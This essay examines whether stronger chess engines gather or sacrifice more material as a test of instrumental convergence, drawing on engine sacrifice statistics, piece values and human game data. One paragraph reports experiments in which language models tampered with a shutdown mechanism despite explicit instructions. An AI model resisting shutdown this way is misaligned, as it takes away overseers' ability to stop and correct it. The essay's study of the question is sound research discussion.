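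Suppose two programs both value a knight at three pawns, and each can give one up for an attack worth 3.5 pawns. The stronger program values the attack correctly and sacrifices the knight, while the weaker one values the attack at 2 and keeps the knight. In another position, the attack is worth only 2.5 pawns, but the weaker program values it at 4, so it sacrifices the knight and the stronger one doesn't. In both positions, the programs differ only in how they value the attack. Kramnik's last two pairings look much like these two cases.

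So better judgment leads to more sacrifices only if weaker programs miss good sacrifices more often than they make bad ones. That is likely for a program that uses Shannon's formula, which omits most kinds of long-term compensation. It is less likely for a program that has learned to attack but not to judge which attacks work, as AlphaZero seems to have done by 64,000 steps.

If a sacrifice is a purchase, AlphaZero could give up pieces in some positions and still value them about as much as everyone else does. Tomašev and colleagues estimated what pieces are worth in AlphaZero's games by having it play 10,000 fast games against itself, at one second per move. They then fitted a formula that predicts the result from the difference in the number of each kind of piece. The formula uses the same tanh function as McGrath and colleagues' but ignores everything except piece counts. Dividing the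 fitted weights by the weight of a pawn gives these values:

| Piece | AlphaZero's games | Usual scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 3.05 | 3 |
| Bishop | 3.33 | 3 |
| Rook | 5.63 | 5 |
| Queen | 9.5 | 9 |

The piece values from AlphaZero's games are all slightly above the usual ones. Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating them as a gold standard, because the games were less varied than human games and tended to last longer. But McGrath and colleagues reached a similar result by predicting the network's evaluations from piece counts. The piece values they found approached the usual ones after 128,000 training steps.

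Tomašev and colleagues also trained AlphaZero on nine variants of chess. One of them, self-capture chess, shows especially well that sacrifice does not require low piece values. In this variant, players may capture their own pieces. Such a move loses material and takes nothing from the opponent, so the player must expect some other benefit. Kramnik, who studied AlphaZero's games, found self-captures in a substantial share of them. AlphaZero used them, for example, to open lines for an attack or to help its king escape a mating attack. Yet the piece values from this variant are close to those of ordinary chess, at 3.10 for a knight, 3.22 for a bishop, 5.34 for a rook and 9.42 for a queen.

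Another variant shows that whether a trade counts as a sacrifice depends on the piece values used. When pawns can also move sideways, they become much more useful, and a knight is worth only 1.8 pawns and a queen 5.92. In this variant AlphaZero often exchanges a knight or bishop for two pawns. An observer using the ordinary scale would count these trades as small sacrifices, although they are roughly even by the variant's own values. A researcher could make the same mistake in ordinary chess by using piece values that don't suit the position.

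The piece values don't fully answer the second view, however, because they show only the ratios between the weights. Dividing by the weight of a pawn makes every pawn worth 1, whatever its original weight. Suppose one program's fitted weights are 0.2 for a pawn, 0.6 for a knight and 1.8 for a queen, and another's are half as large. Both programs would appear in the table as 1, 3 and 9. But in an otherwise level position, an extra pawn would raise the predicted result by about 0.2 for the first program and 0.1 for the second, on a scale from −1 to 1.

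AlphaZero could therefore have kept the usual ratios between pieces while giving material as a whole less weight compared with king safety or mobility. That would fit both the table and the decline that ChessBase describes. To test this, researchers would have to compare the weights of weaker and stronger programs on the same positions, before dividing them by the pawn's weight.

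## The view that games cannot settle the matter

Suppose researchers made that comparison and found that stronger programs give each pawn less weight. A skeptic could accept the finding and still deny that we can learn anything from it about capable agents in general, for any of three reasons: a chess program can act only on the board, chess players are rivals, and a loose enough definition of "resource" will fit any finding.

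### The closed world

Omohundro's argument about chess-playing machines also covers shutdown. An agent can't play chess once it has been turned off, so according to Self-Aware Systems, an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, points out that no chess engine resists shutdown, even when it is about to give checkmate.

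Boudry is right about the engines, but their behavior can't be evidence for or against Omohundro's argument. An engine searches only legal moves, none of which can prevent a shutdown or acquire computing power. An engine that would do either if it could therefore behaves exactly like one that wouldn't.

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on the blog of the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, goes further and argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined. By definition, the program can't step outside chess to win, however much computing power it has. The post concedes that a program whose search space included actions in the world would find the tactics Omohundro describes. Its example is a military drone that can identify and kill people. If we teach such a drone chess, we shouldn't be surprised when it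 kills its opponent. So the two sides agree that a program with a wider range of actions could use these tactics, but disagree about whether an ordinary chess program could.

A similar dispute followed the LessWrong post *Against Instrumental Convergence*, which argues that most possible minds won't seek resources unless someone selects them for it. One commenter proposed that any agent that plans toward imagined futures will tend to seek resources. The author replied with the counterexample of a chess program. It plans toward an imagined win, but if its planning covers only chess moves, it will never consider drugging its opponent or finding more processors. The author admitted that such a restriction "isn't very reliable", especially outside games.

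The author also argued that AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to seek computing power. If a random change made one version try to get more, the attempt wouldn't help it in the simulated games, so it would probably lose to the original and training would discard it. DeepMind actually adjusted a single network continually instead of holding contests between versions, but the conclusion still holds because the network produces only move preferences and evaluations, and training changes them only to fit the games better.

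Another commenter gave the best reply to the closed-world argument. If a step is useful in many chess plans, a program that reasons from consequences should take it often. A dangerous program would plan in terms of the physical world rather than the board, but the reasoning would be the same. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* likewise treats a chess program that searches far ahead as reasoning from consequences within a narrow domain.

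The post's author wasn't satisfied, and argued that Bostrom would presumably expect a chess program to behave like the machine in his example, which turns the Earth into computing hardware to solve a mathematical problem. The author added that the problem wouldn't be interesting if designers could so easily confine the tendency to a chessboard. But Bostrom's machine can act on the physical world, and whether the problem is interesting doesn't affect what chess programs do with their pieces.

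Chess also came up in the comments on Abram Demski's *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), another LessWrong post. The post argued that using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI did with o1, makes them less safe. A commenter defending the post claimed that training on feedback from human raters, which is frequent, leads to almost no instrumental convergence, while training on chess, where feedback is rare, leads to plenty. The likely reason is that a program given only the final result must work out which earlier steps help.

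A critic replied that programs have long been superhuman at chess, yet chess gives them little incentive for very strong convergence. The post's defender then described chess as a bounded universe in which convergence "stays contained". The critic agreed that chess is an extreme example and expected more realistic cases to show convergence at least locally.

Games can still answer the narrower question of whether an agent rewarded only for winning discovers that certain things on the board are worth having. If it doesn't, the general argument has a problem, since nothing in it is specific to the physical world. If it does, we still don't know what the agent would do with a wider choice of actions.

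To find out whether agents resist shutdown, researchers need to test agents that have that choice, which a chess match does not offer. In a discussion of Boudry's essay at Human Progress, a reader cited experiments by Palisade Research on 13 language models, with more than 100,000 trials. Each model was given a simple task and could tamper with a shutdown mechanism. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to. Boudry answered that the behavior depended so much on wording and context that it looked like role-play, not a stable drive. The reader replied that even unstable resistance shows that the models are not always indifferent to shutdown.

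### Rivalry

Chess is a zero-sum game, so whatever improves one player's prospects worsens the other's by the same amount. Capturing an enemy rook is therefore close to the goal itself, and we can explain it without assuming a general tendency to gather resources. Outside games, agents can often gain together or leave each other alone, so a program's habit of taking enemy pieces may be weak evidence of what it would do there.

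Much depends on rivalry in the invented coin game. When only the first player to pay 200 coins wins, a raid on the opponent's worker can decide the outcome.

Now suppose that each player succeeds by paying 200 coins, whatever the other does. An investor who buys two workers still finishes at minute 7. One who buys a worker and a raid still finishes at minute 10, but now gets nothing in return for the three-minute delay.

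If the players can cooperate, the raid is even worse. Suppose each player earns 15 coins a minute instead of 10 when both players' workers work together. A player who keeps the starting 100 coins then finishes at minute 7. A player who spends 50 coins destroying the other's worker has 50 coins left, earns 10 a minute, and finishes at minute 15.

Buying workers would make sense even without a rival, but the raid would not. Rivalry is therefore a good reason not to treat chess captures as evidence about agents in general, but a weaker reason to ignore how players build up their own resources.

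Even between rivals, a player can take more resources and still lose. In Othello, the program The Moor took nearly all the discs during a game and still lost to Iago. In a zero-sum game, whatever improves one side's chances worsens the other's, but we can't infer from this whether a particular disc or pawn improves anyone's chances. We still have to find out for each game whether stronger players take more.

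Some resources outside games are also scarce enough to make agents rivals. Two companies that want the same limited supply of computer chips are more like chess opponents than like Tarsney's friends choosing a pizza. A finding from chess is therefore more relevant to them than to agents that can all get what they want.

### Circularity

Game records cannot disprove the claim that stronger programs gather more resources if "resource" can be redefined after the results are in. Suppose stronger chess programs turn out to have less material but more mobility, meaning more legal moves. Someone who expected them to gather more can say that mobility was the true resource. If mobility falls too, they can switch to king safety, and then to space or time. Eventually "resource" means "whatever improves the chance of winning", and stronger programs have more of that by definition.

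The claim that stronger programs sacrifice more has the same weakness. Every move gives up something, if only the chance to play a different move, so anyone who makes this claim can always find a resource that the programs gave up.

Switching from material to mobility as the measure of resources can be justified. Shannon's formula included legal moves in 1950, and Slater studied them the same year, so a researcher could have predicted decades ago that stronger programs would have more legal moves. The problem is choosing the resource after seeing the results. If researchers check 20 independent quantities unrelated to strength, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to rise with it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

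Goals can be defined as loosely as resources. *Against Instrumental Convergence* grants that every agent may maximize some utility function, a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes. But that function may only restate what the agent does, in which case we can't infer from it that the agent will seek resources.

A commenter made a related objection to the post's own claim about random minds, arguing that unless the author says how to draw them, anyone can pick a method that makes the claim true. The author doubted that the method mattered much but suggested drawing programs at random, with probabilities based on their length, and keeping those that pass a simple test, such as classifying a set of cat pictures.

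Turner and colleagues' formula for POWER avoids some of this trouble, because it requires researchers to specify the environment and the range of goals. But the range has to be wide. POWER is an average over the goals in that range, so if winning is the only one, POWER measures only how well a perfect player would do from the position. "Strong players seek POWER" would then mean that strong players seek winning positions, which nobody disputes.

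Turner also argues, in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, that anyone who predicts bad outcomes from AI must take a position on how AI systems tend to select plans, because the set of possible plans doesn't determine which one a system will choose. For example, a chess program in a won position may have both a quick mate and a slower win that captures more pieces. Both count as wins under the rules, so we can't predict which it will play without knowing how it chooses.

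The claim about resources is refutable only if researchers name the resource in advance and measure it separately from the chance of winning. Pieces and legal moves qualify because researchers can count them using only the rules. An engine's evaluation doesn't qualify because it estimates the result. Piece values fitted to the same games don't qualify either, because they depend on who won.

A researcher could predict, for example, that the stronger of two engines will have more material, counted on the usual scale, at move 30 against the same opponents. If it has less, the prediction has failed. The researcher can still propose that mobility matters more than material, but needs new games to test that idea.

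Arbital gives a reason to think such predictions are possible. You would have to play as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know exactly where it would move, but you could still be confident that it would beat a weaker player. Instrumental convergence is the further idea that we may also be able to predict some of what happens along the way, such as the piece count at move 30.

### Where the three views part

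The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. Do stronger engines give up more material? People who expect stronger agents to gather more predict that they will keep more of their own pieces against comparable opponents. People who expect more sacrifices predict the reverse. Skeptics can accept either answer as a fact about chess.

2. What is a unit of material worth to a stronger engine? It may sacrifice more often only because it finds more compensation, with a pawn worth as much to it as before. If an extra pawn changes its evaluation less than it changes a weaker engine's, then it also relies less on material.

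3. Do arbitrary goals lead to the same means? If engines with many unrelated goals all seek mobility, then mobility is more than another name for the chance of winning.

4. Does gathering stop when the win is safe? Further pieces do nothing for an agent that needs only to win. If it keeps collecting them, it may be insuring against its own mistakes, or it may have no reason to prefer one way of winning to another. Neither explanation requires a goal of having more.

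5. What happens where players can produce resources, as in StarCraft? If stronger players build more, we can't explain it as denial alone, although they are still building in order to beat someone.

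## Whether stronger chess engines sacrifice more material

Pohl's testing site has the most direct evidence on the first of these questions. Besides rating chess engines, Pohl publishes how often each one sacrifices material in the games it wins. Pohl designed these statistics to rank engines by how aggressively they play, not to show whether stronger players give up more, but they cover a very large number of games and engines of very different strength.

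### How Pohl counts sacrifices

Pohl's program, the EAS-Tool (Engine Aggressiveness Statistics), searches finished games for sacrifices. It counts a win as containing a sacrifice if the winner was behind in material for at least eight half-moves in a row, a threshold that filters out ordinary exchanges. It then reports the percentage of each engine's wins that contained a sacrifice.

Most of these sacrifices are small. In *Sacrifice Games Search Tool released*, Pohl reports using an earlier program to find 603 sacrifices in 7,000 games by a February 2022 version of Stockfish. Of these, 374 were worth one pawn and 149 were worth two.

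The eight-move rule sometimes counts a trade as a sacrifice. Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine Rebel, gave an example in *Aggression Test* (2024), a discussion on the computer chess forum TalkChess. Black took White's queen on move 24, White gave a series of checks, and White took Black's queen on move 29. The tool counted this as a queen sacrifice because White needed nine half-moves to retake. Pohl replied that allowing a longer delay would miss many real sacrifices.

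In the same discussion, the programmer Christopher Whittington argued that the tool fails to separate tactical sacrifices from those made for a lasting improvement in the position. To exclude the tactical ones, he would count a sacrifice only if the engine is still behind in material at the end of its predicted line of play and yet evaluates its position as better. Without this test, he expects the tool to report more false sacrifices for engines that are faster and search deeper, with the most for the latest Stockfish. He gave no counts, but the distinction matters because deeper search alone can make even a program that uses Shannon's formula give up a queen.

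Pohl leaves out lost games because the moves alone don't show whether the loser sacrificed a piece or blundered it. An engine therefore gets no credit for sacrifices that fail.

The games come from a tournament in which 16 engines each play 1,000 games against every other engine, for a total of 120,000. Each engine has three minutes per game plus one second per move (Pohl, 2024, *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*). The openings favor White, as in Pohl's tests of Stockfish. In the February 2024 tournament, White won 48.2% of the games and Black 4.8%, so about 91% of wins went to the side that started with the advantage. The sacrifice figures therefore mostly describe how engines win from a good position.

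### Sixteen engines in 2024

The table combines the ratings and sacrifice figures that Pohl posted in February 2024 in *Experimental testrun of Revenge 1.0, testing my EAS-tool*. The last column, calculated from Pohl's results, shows how many of every 100 games each engine won with a sacrifice.

| Engine | Rating | Wins with a sacrifice | Sacrifice wins per 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | 3821 | 20.06% | 10.2 |
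| Torch 1 | 3783 | 15.17% | 7.0 |
| KomodoDragon 3.3 | 3749 | 15.14% | 6.3 |
| Berserk 12 | 3725 | 9.19% | 3.5 |
| RubiChess 240112 | 3667 | 14.39% | 4.2 |
| Ethereal 14.25 | 3666 | 13.23% | 3.8 |
| Caissa 1.16 | 3665 | 10.48% | 3.0 |
| Obsidian 10.0 | 3653 | 12.09% | 3.3 |
| Seer 2.8.0 | 3621 | 8.24% | 1.9 |
| CSTal 2.0 | 3604 | 10.20% | 2.0 |
| Clover 6.1 | 3596 | 9.37% | 1.8 |
| Koivisto 9.2 | 3589 | 6.28% | 1.2 |
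| Alexandria 6.0 | 3584 | 10.94% | 1.9 |
| Rebel EAS | 3573 | 15.98% | 2.6 |
| RofChade 3.1 | 3566 | 8.79% | 1.4 |
| Revenge 1.0 | 3385 | 31.18% | 1.0 |

The strongest engine sacrifices in a fifth of its wins, about three times as often as Koivisto. But the weakest engine, Revenge, sacrifices more often than any other.

Pohl doesn't calculate how closely strength and sacrifice are related, but we can do so from the table. We rank the engines from 1 to 16 by rating and again by their share of wins with a sacrifice. If d is the difference between an engine's two ranks and n is the number of engines, Spearman's rank correlation is

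ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Stockfish is first in strength and second in sacrifices, so its d² is 1. Revenge is last in strength and first in sacrifices, so its d² is 15², or 225. The d² values for all 16 engines add up to 518, which gives a correlation of 0.24. With 16 engines, chance produces a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in 20, so 0.24 is no evidence of a link.

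Revenge and Rebel EAS account for two-thirds of that total. Revenge has a reputation for aggressive play, and Schröder used Pohl's tool to rework Rebel's training data so that the engine would sacrifice more, as Pohl explains in *Willow 4.0 (final release for now)*, another TalkChess discussion. Without Revenge, the correlation is 0.50, and without either engine it is 0.74. The three strongest of the remaining 14 engines are also the three that sacrifice most, in the same order.

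The reason to leave these two engines out is that their style reflects what people wanted from them more than the effects of strength. But this choice was made after seeing the data, so the 0.74 is best treated as a prediction to test on other games.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Uri Blass, a regular on TalkChess, gave the example of an engine that wins one game in 100 and sacrifices material in that win. An improved version wins ten, two of them with sacrifices. The number of wins with a sacrifice has doubled, but their share of all wins has fallen from 100% to 20%.

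If we rank the engines by sacrifice wins per 100 games instead, the correlation with strength is 0.91, and Revenge drops from first place to last. This isn't good evidence for a link either. Stronger engines win more games, so this rate would rise with strength even if all engines sacrificed in the same share of their wins.

### The pattern in later games

*The Engine Aggressiveness Score Ratinglist* (Pohl, 2025) gives June 2025 figures for 16 engines from a later tournament. No engine stands out as Revenge did, and the share of wins with a sacrifice ranges from 7.11% for Viridithas to 22.14% for Stockfish 17.1. The correlation between strength and sacrifice, calculated in the same way, is only 0.17, compared with 0.74 for the earlier tournament.

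Even this small correlation depends on Stockfish, which appears twice in the list because Pohl includes a development version. The two versions are the strongest engines and sacrifice the most. If we count Stockfish only once, the correlation is almost exactly zero, and without either version it is −0.24. We also chose these exclusions after seeing the data, but they show how little the list supports a general trend. In the 2024 table, the correlation among ordinary engines is still 0.68 when we also remove Stockfish.

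KomodoDragon 3.3 helps to explain the change. The same version appears in both lists, and its share of wins with a sacrifice fell only slightly, from 15.14% to 14.11%. But it dropped from third to eighth in strength as other engines overtook it, and some of those, such as Obsidian and Alexandria, sacrifice less often.

The newest figures compare versions of Stockfish and come from *VLTC Stockfish testing* (Pohl, 2026), updated in late November 2026. Each version plays 3,000 games against Stockfish 19, with 30 minutes per game plus five seconds per move. Ratings are now measured relative to Stockfish 19, so Stockfish 16's rating differs slightly from its 2024 rating.

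| Version | Rating | Wins with a sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | 3811 | 9.57% |
| Stockfish 16.1 | 3830 | 14.06% |
| Stockfish 17 | 3846 | 12.42% |
| Stockfish 17.1 | 3857 | 15.11% |
| Stockfish 18 | 3875 | 10.25% |
| Stockfish 19 | 3905 | 10.00% |

The correlation for these six releases is 0.03. For the full list of 14 engines, which also includes development versions and programs derived from Stockfish, it is −0.23. The older versions rarely beat Stockfish 19, so their figures are based on few wins. Stockfish 16 had about 230 wins, 22 of them with a sacrifice, while Pohl recommends at least 400 to 500 wins per engine. Sampling error could move Stockfish 16's figure by about four percentage points either way. A small effect of strength could easily go undetected in this data.

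All these engines are far stronger than any human, so the lists might not show a trend that appears only over a wider range of strength. Pohl also ran the tool on the games of 39 famous human players. Veselin Topalov had the highest share of wins with a sacrifice, at 11.99%, and Mikhail Tal, a world champion known for his sacrifices, had 9.06%. Stockfish 16's share was higher, at 20%, but Pohl warns that the tool can fail on human games because of blunders and losses on time. The human wins in the sample were also shorter, at about 40 to 45 moves on average compared with about 70 for Stockfish, so the humans had fewer opportunities to sacrifice.

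### Successive versions of one engine

Different engines have different designs, so comparing versions of a single engine is often more informative. The engine Patricia is a good case because Pohl tested five versions of it against the same 14 opponents. Pohl (2026), in *Patricia*, gives these results:

| Version | Rating | Wins with a sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Patricia 3.1 | 3209 | 51.6% |
| Patricia 4.0 | 3381 | 47.0% |
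| Patricia 5.0 | 3465 | 50.8% |
| Patricia 5.1 | 3509 | 54.7% |
| Patricia 5.0 xtremeEAS | 3395 | 57.3% |

From version 3.1 to version 5.1, Patricia gained 300 points and continued to sacrifice in about half its wins, so an engine can become much stronger without sacrificing less. This doesn't show that strength leads to sacrifice, because Patricia's author, Adam Kulju, was trying to increase both. Kulju used the EAS-Tool to measure progress during development.

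Patricia's xtremeEAS version always uses an especially aggressive neural network that Patricia normally uses only when playing humans at reduced strength. The share of its wins that include sacrifices is 6.5 percentage points higher than the regular version 5.0's, and its rating is 70 points lower. Similarly, the engines on the wider list that sacrifice in about half their wins are all rated at least 250 points below the best engines.

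Kulju's notes on the engine Patricia, *patricia devlog*, suggest how an engine can get stronger without changing its style. Kulju began experimenting with two networks, one that sacrifices a lot in the middlegame and a more solid one for the endgame. Since engines rarely sacrifice in the endgame, a better endgame network should make Patricia stronger without making it much less aggressive. Increasing its aggression was harder, and Kulju needed months of attempts and hundreds of networks before retraining made a clear difference.

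Other engines have sacrificed less as they improved. Seer gained 159 points between versions 2.3 and 2.5, while its share of wins with a sacrifice fell from 16.77% to 11.57%. Pohl calls this typical in the discussion *Seer 2.0.0* (2022). Schröder agreed, and suggested that neural networks improve by becoming more balanced, which makes them less aggressive. Revenge 3.0 sacrifices in 13.18% of its wins, compared with 31.18% for version 1.0, and one user attributed its greater strength to safer play.

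Stockfish is a counterexample. Pohl tested Stockfish 16 both with its neural network and with only its handwritten evaluation. The network made it 295 points stronger and raised the share of wins with a sacrifice from 17.13% to 21.29%. Each percentage is based on thousands of wins, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two versions faced different sets of opponents.

We would expect this result if a better evaluation function detects compensation that a handwritten one misses. But a new evaluation can also change an engine's style without making it stronger. Pohl found that when Stockfish's developers introduced a new network design in February 2022, the number of sacrifices in 7,000 games rose from 460 to 603, although the new version scored no better against the same opponents.

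### Do strong engines only exploit mistakes?

Kulju, who wrote the engine Willow before Patricia, objected to Pohl's ranking because Stockfish and Torch were far ahead of the others. This suggested to Kulju that the tool was largely measuring "engines taking advantage of tactical mistakes by other engines", not an aggressive style. A strong engine facing weaker ones may often find a winning combination that begins with a sacrifice. If that were the main explanation, Stockfish would sacrifice often because its opponents' mistakes gave it the chance.

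Pohl ran the Revenge test to answer this objection. All 15 opponents were rated at least 181 points above Revenge. Revenge won only 465 of its 15,000 games, but about 145 of those wins contained a sacrifice. Pohl considered this proof that Kulju was wrong. Kulju (2024) conceded in the same discussion that the two strongest engines now seemed to be at the top by coincidence, but still expected an engine to benefit from seeing tactics that others miss. Pohl agreed that very strong engines have a small advantage.

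Kulju had also found that an engine's aggression did not always rise or fall with its strength. An early version of Patricia was 50 points stronger than Willow 2.4 but scored far lower on Pohl's aggression scale, which combines sacrifices with other statistics such as quick wins. Kulju then changed Patricia specifically to raise this score, and the score tripled with no loss of strength.

The Revenge test refutes the claim that only a dominant engine can get a high score, but it doesn't explain why Stockfish gets one. Revenge may sacrifice because of its style and Stockfish because its opponents make mistakes, and the tool would record both in the same way. Using so few wins is also a problem, because a weak engine may beat much stronger opponents mainly when a surprising attack works. Its wins would then contain more sacrifices than its games in general.

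A forum user called chesskobra asked for more direct evidence, namely that an engine plays equally aggressively against stronger and weaker opponents. Pohl pointed to the page with the Revenge test, but Revenge faced only stronger opponents there, so the test doesn't include that comparison.

Schröder later made this comparison. In results posted in the discussion *EAS-Tool V6.0*, he tested a number of engines against three groups of opponents with average ratings of about 3400, 3500 and 3578. These are the shares of wins with a sacrifice for four of the engines:

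| Engine | Opponents at 3400 | Opponents at 3500 | Opponents at 3578 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17.1 | 23.25% | 23.82% | 24.02% |
| Fritz 20 | 22.08% | 19.49% | 20.95% |
| Patricia 5.0 | 51.47% | 51.51% | 53.59% |
| Rebel Extreme 1.1 | 50.67% | 49.71% | 50.85% |

Stockfish's figure rose slightly as its opponents got better, although it should have fallen if Stockfish sacrificed mainly because they made mistakes. The aggressive engines also kept their style against all three groups of opponents, which counts against the idea that a weaker engine's share rises because only its surprising attacks succeed. These results support Pohl's position better than the Revenge test does, though even the strongest group was far weaker than Stockfish.

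Stockfish, however, sacrificed less often in its wins against a newer version of itself. Stockfish 16 sacrificed in 20.06% of its wins against the other engines in 2024, but in only 9.57% of its wins against Stockfish 19. Stockfish 17.1 sacrificed in 22.14% of its wins in the 2025 tournament and 15.11% of its wins against Stockfish 19. An opponent that makes fewer mistakes would explain the drop. But the games against Stockfish 19 were also much longer, which gave both sides more time to avoid mistakes, so we can't separate the effect of the opponent from the effect of thinking time.

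Some other engines in Schröder's test changed even more. Koivisto 9.2's share was 6.28% in Pohl's 2024 list but 1.27% as part of the 3500 group, and RofChade 3.1's was 8.79% and 1.58%. Schröder doesn't explain these differences. Most of the engines he was testing are exceptionally aggressive, so Koivisto and RofChade may often have won by accepting unsound sacrifices and keeping the extra material.

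McMonigle had warned about this kind of problem in 2022, pointing out that Pohl's aggression score depends on an engine's opponents, whereas an Elo rating is not supposed to. McMonigle suggested adjusting the score for the opponents' strength. Pohl replied with the example of two engines fairly close in strength. Slow Chess 2.9 sacrificed in 23.99% of its wins and Berserk 9 in 10.09%, although Berserk had the higher rating and scored better against its opponents. McMonigle accepted that the list could identify real differences in style, but only between engines that had faced similar opponents.

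So Kulju's objection doesn't account for the statistics in general, since engines of similar strength differ widely in aggression and aggressive engines remain aggressive against better opponents. But it may still explain part of Stockfish's lead. That lead would be evidence that strength causes sacrifice only if Stockfish sacrificed as often against engines of equal strength, and the 2026 games suggest that it doesn't.

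### Lost games, material and search depth

The biggest gap in Pohl's data is that it leaves out lost games. Suppose two engines each play 100 games and win 40. The first sacrifices in 20 games and wins all of them, so half its wins contain a sacrifice. The second sacrifices in 40 games but wins only 10 of them, so a quarter of its wins contain one. The second engine sacrifices twice as often, but the tool would rate it half as aggressive. Since a better player's sacrifices presumably fail less often, this could make strong engines look more willing to sacrifice than they are.

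Frank Quisinsky, who also tests engines, told Pohl that the tool was of no use without lost games. He was mainly concerned about engines that attack recklessly and lose quickly, and wanted to count those losses alongside the quick wins. Including lost games would require a way to tell sacrifices from blunders, such as Whittington's proposal to check what the engine expected when it made the move. For that check, researchers would need the engine's evaluation and expected line as well as the moves.

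Pohl's figures also don't measure how much material engines have on average, so we can't use them to determine whether stronger engines accumulate more. An engine could sacrifice in a fifth of its wins and still be ahead in material at move 30 in most of its games, because sacrifices are fairly rare and mostly small.

None of these comparisons varies search depth alone. New versions usually differ in both search and evaluation, and the two Stockfish 16 tests changed the evaluation. No one seems to have published sacrifice counts or average material for one engine at several search depths. The closest experiment is from 2022, when Pohl ran the engine Pedone 3 at 37 strength settings, with ratings from 1515 to 3350. That range is about four times as wide as the one in the 2024 table. Pohl published only the ratings, but all 40,500 games are available for download, so anyone could count the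 sacrifices and the pieces.

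## What a piece is worth to stronger and weaker players

An engine may sacrifice often and still depend heavily on every piece it keeps. To see whether material is worth more or less to stronger players, we need to measure how much an extra piece improves a player's chances at different skill levels. We can compare skill and material on one scale by expressing both in rating points.

### A knight in rating points

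Pav did this with games from Lichess, a free chess server. Simply comparing piece counts with results would be misleading, because skill affects both. Better players win more pieces, and they also do more with the pieces they have. Pav shows this in a causal diagram with three arrows:

- skill → position
- skill → result
- position → result

Only the third arrow is the value of the pieces. To isolate it, Pav has to adjust for skill, which nobody can observe directly, so the model uses ratings calculated from each player's earlier games. It is a logistic regression, which here amounts to the Elo formula with piece counts added to the difference in ratings:

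p / (1 − p) = 10^(D/400)

D = 14 + 0.94 × Δrating + 68 × Δpawns + 195 × Δknights + 214 × Δbishops + 311 × Δrooks + 650 × Δqueens

Here p is White's chance of winning, with a draw counted as half a win, and each Δ is White's figure minus Black's. The 14 is White's advantage from moving first. The full model also has a term of about 3 points for the player whose turn it is.

Suppose two players have the same rating and White is a knight ahead. D is then 14 + 195 = 209, so White's odds are 10^(209/400), or about 3.3 to 1, and its expected score is 77%. If Black has the extra knight instead, Black's expected score is 74%. An extra knight makes up for a rating deficit of about 207 points, since 0.94 × 207 is about 195.

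The data came from four million games played in 2013 and 2014 by people rated at least 1200, with at least five minutes per player. Pav took one random position from each game and dropped those where the next move was a capture, which left three million. This filter removes many unfinished exchanges, and without it the value of a knight falls from 195 points to 147. Pav also corrected for errors in the ratings, but this barely changed the piece values.

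Pieces become more valuable as the game goes on. A knight is worth 97 points between moves 5 and 10 but 261 between moves 35 and 40. One likely reason is that fewer pieces remain, so each makes more difference.

Pav also had Stockfish 17.1 play itself from starting positions with pieces missing. It played 461,000 games of standard chess at four strength settings, with a search depth of at most 7. The table compares the values in rating points.

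| Extra piece | Human games, all stages | Human games, moves 5 to 10 | Stockfish, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 68 | 23 | 93 |
| Knight | 195 | 97 | 250 |
| Bishop | 214 | 112 | 274 |
| Rook | 311 | 174 | 333 |
| Queen | 650 | 379 | 460 |

An extra pawn, knight or bishop at the start of a Stockfish game is worth more than twice as much as the same lead early in a human game, and an extra rook is worth nearly twice as much. Pav suggests that Stockfish may be better at exploiting extra material, or that early leads in human games may often be less decisive than they look. For example, a human player who is a pawn behind on move 8 may have given it up for faster development, whereas Pav removed pieces from the Stockfish games without giving anything in return. Pav leaves the question open, and the comparison can't separate the effect of playing strength from these other differences.

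### How the value changes with rating

Pav's formula gives a knight the same value at every rating, so it can't show whether that value rises with strength. In *How some common material imbalances affect your win-rate*, Buffett looked for such a change in 100 million Lichess games, grouped by the players' ratings. Buffett expected material to matter much less to weak players, but the effect of most advantages was fairly stable across ratings. For example, having the only pair of bishops made players rated 1200 to 1400 about 4% to 5% more likely to win, and players above 2200 gained about as much.

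The main exception was having two minor pieces (bishops or knights) against a rook, a lead of one point on the usual scale. This made players rated 1000 to 1200 only about 8% more likely to win, compared with 35% for players above 2200. Two minor pieces have to work together to be stronger than a rook, which takes skill. Having two rooks against a queen is also a one-point lead, but it was a slight disadvantage even for players above 2200.

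Other evidence comes from engine evaluations, which include the position as well as the pieces. *How Lost is a Losing Position?*, by the Lichess user plentifulnoodles, used samples of 1,000 three-minute games at various rating levels to fit a curve from Stockfish's evaluation to the players' average score. The curve was steeper at higher ratings. In even positions, players at all levels scored about the same, and being one pawn behind made little more difference to masters than to beginners. At about three pawns, stronger players were better at winning when ahead. In almost lost positions, the chance of escaping defeat varied by up to 10% with skill.

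In a league with much longer games, plentifulnoodles found that players who were a knight behind still scored about 25%, which agrees well with Pav's formula.

University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), a set of course notes, describes the same change in slope. The notes fit a curve to more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated about 2000:

e = A + (1 − 2A) / (1 + exp(−Bv))

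Here v is the engine's evaluation and e is the expected score. A is about 0.025, so a player who is hopelessly behind still scores around 2.5%. B sets the slope and depends on how strong the players are, which makes it hard to give an engine's evaluation a single meaning for all players. By contrast, a 100-point rating difference corresponds to much the same expected score at any level.

These results are compatible with Buffett's if strength matters little for small leads and more for large ones. But a steeper curve doesn't reflect material alone, because a player can be three pawns worse according to Stockfish without having lost any material.

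Handicap games suggest a much larger effect. In these games, called odds games, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated how large a rating gap is needed to make up for a missing knight, as quoted by titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* The estimates are:

| Player without a knight | Equal opponent | Value of the knight |
|---|---|---|
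| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
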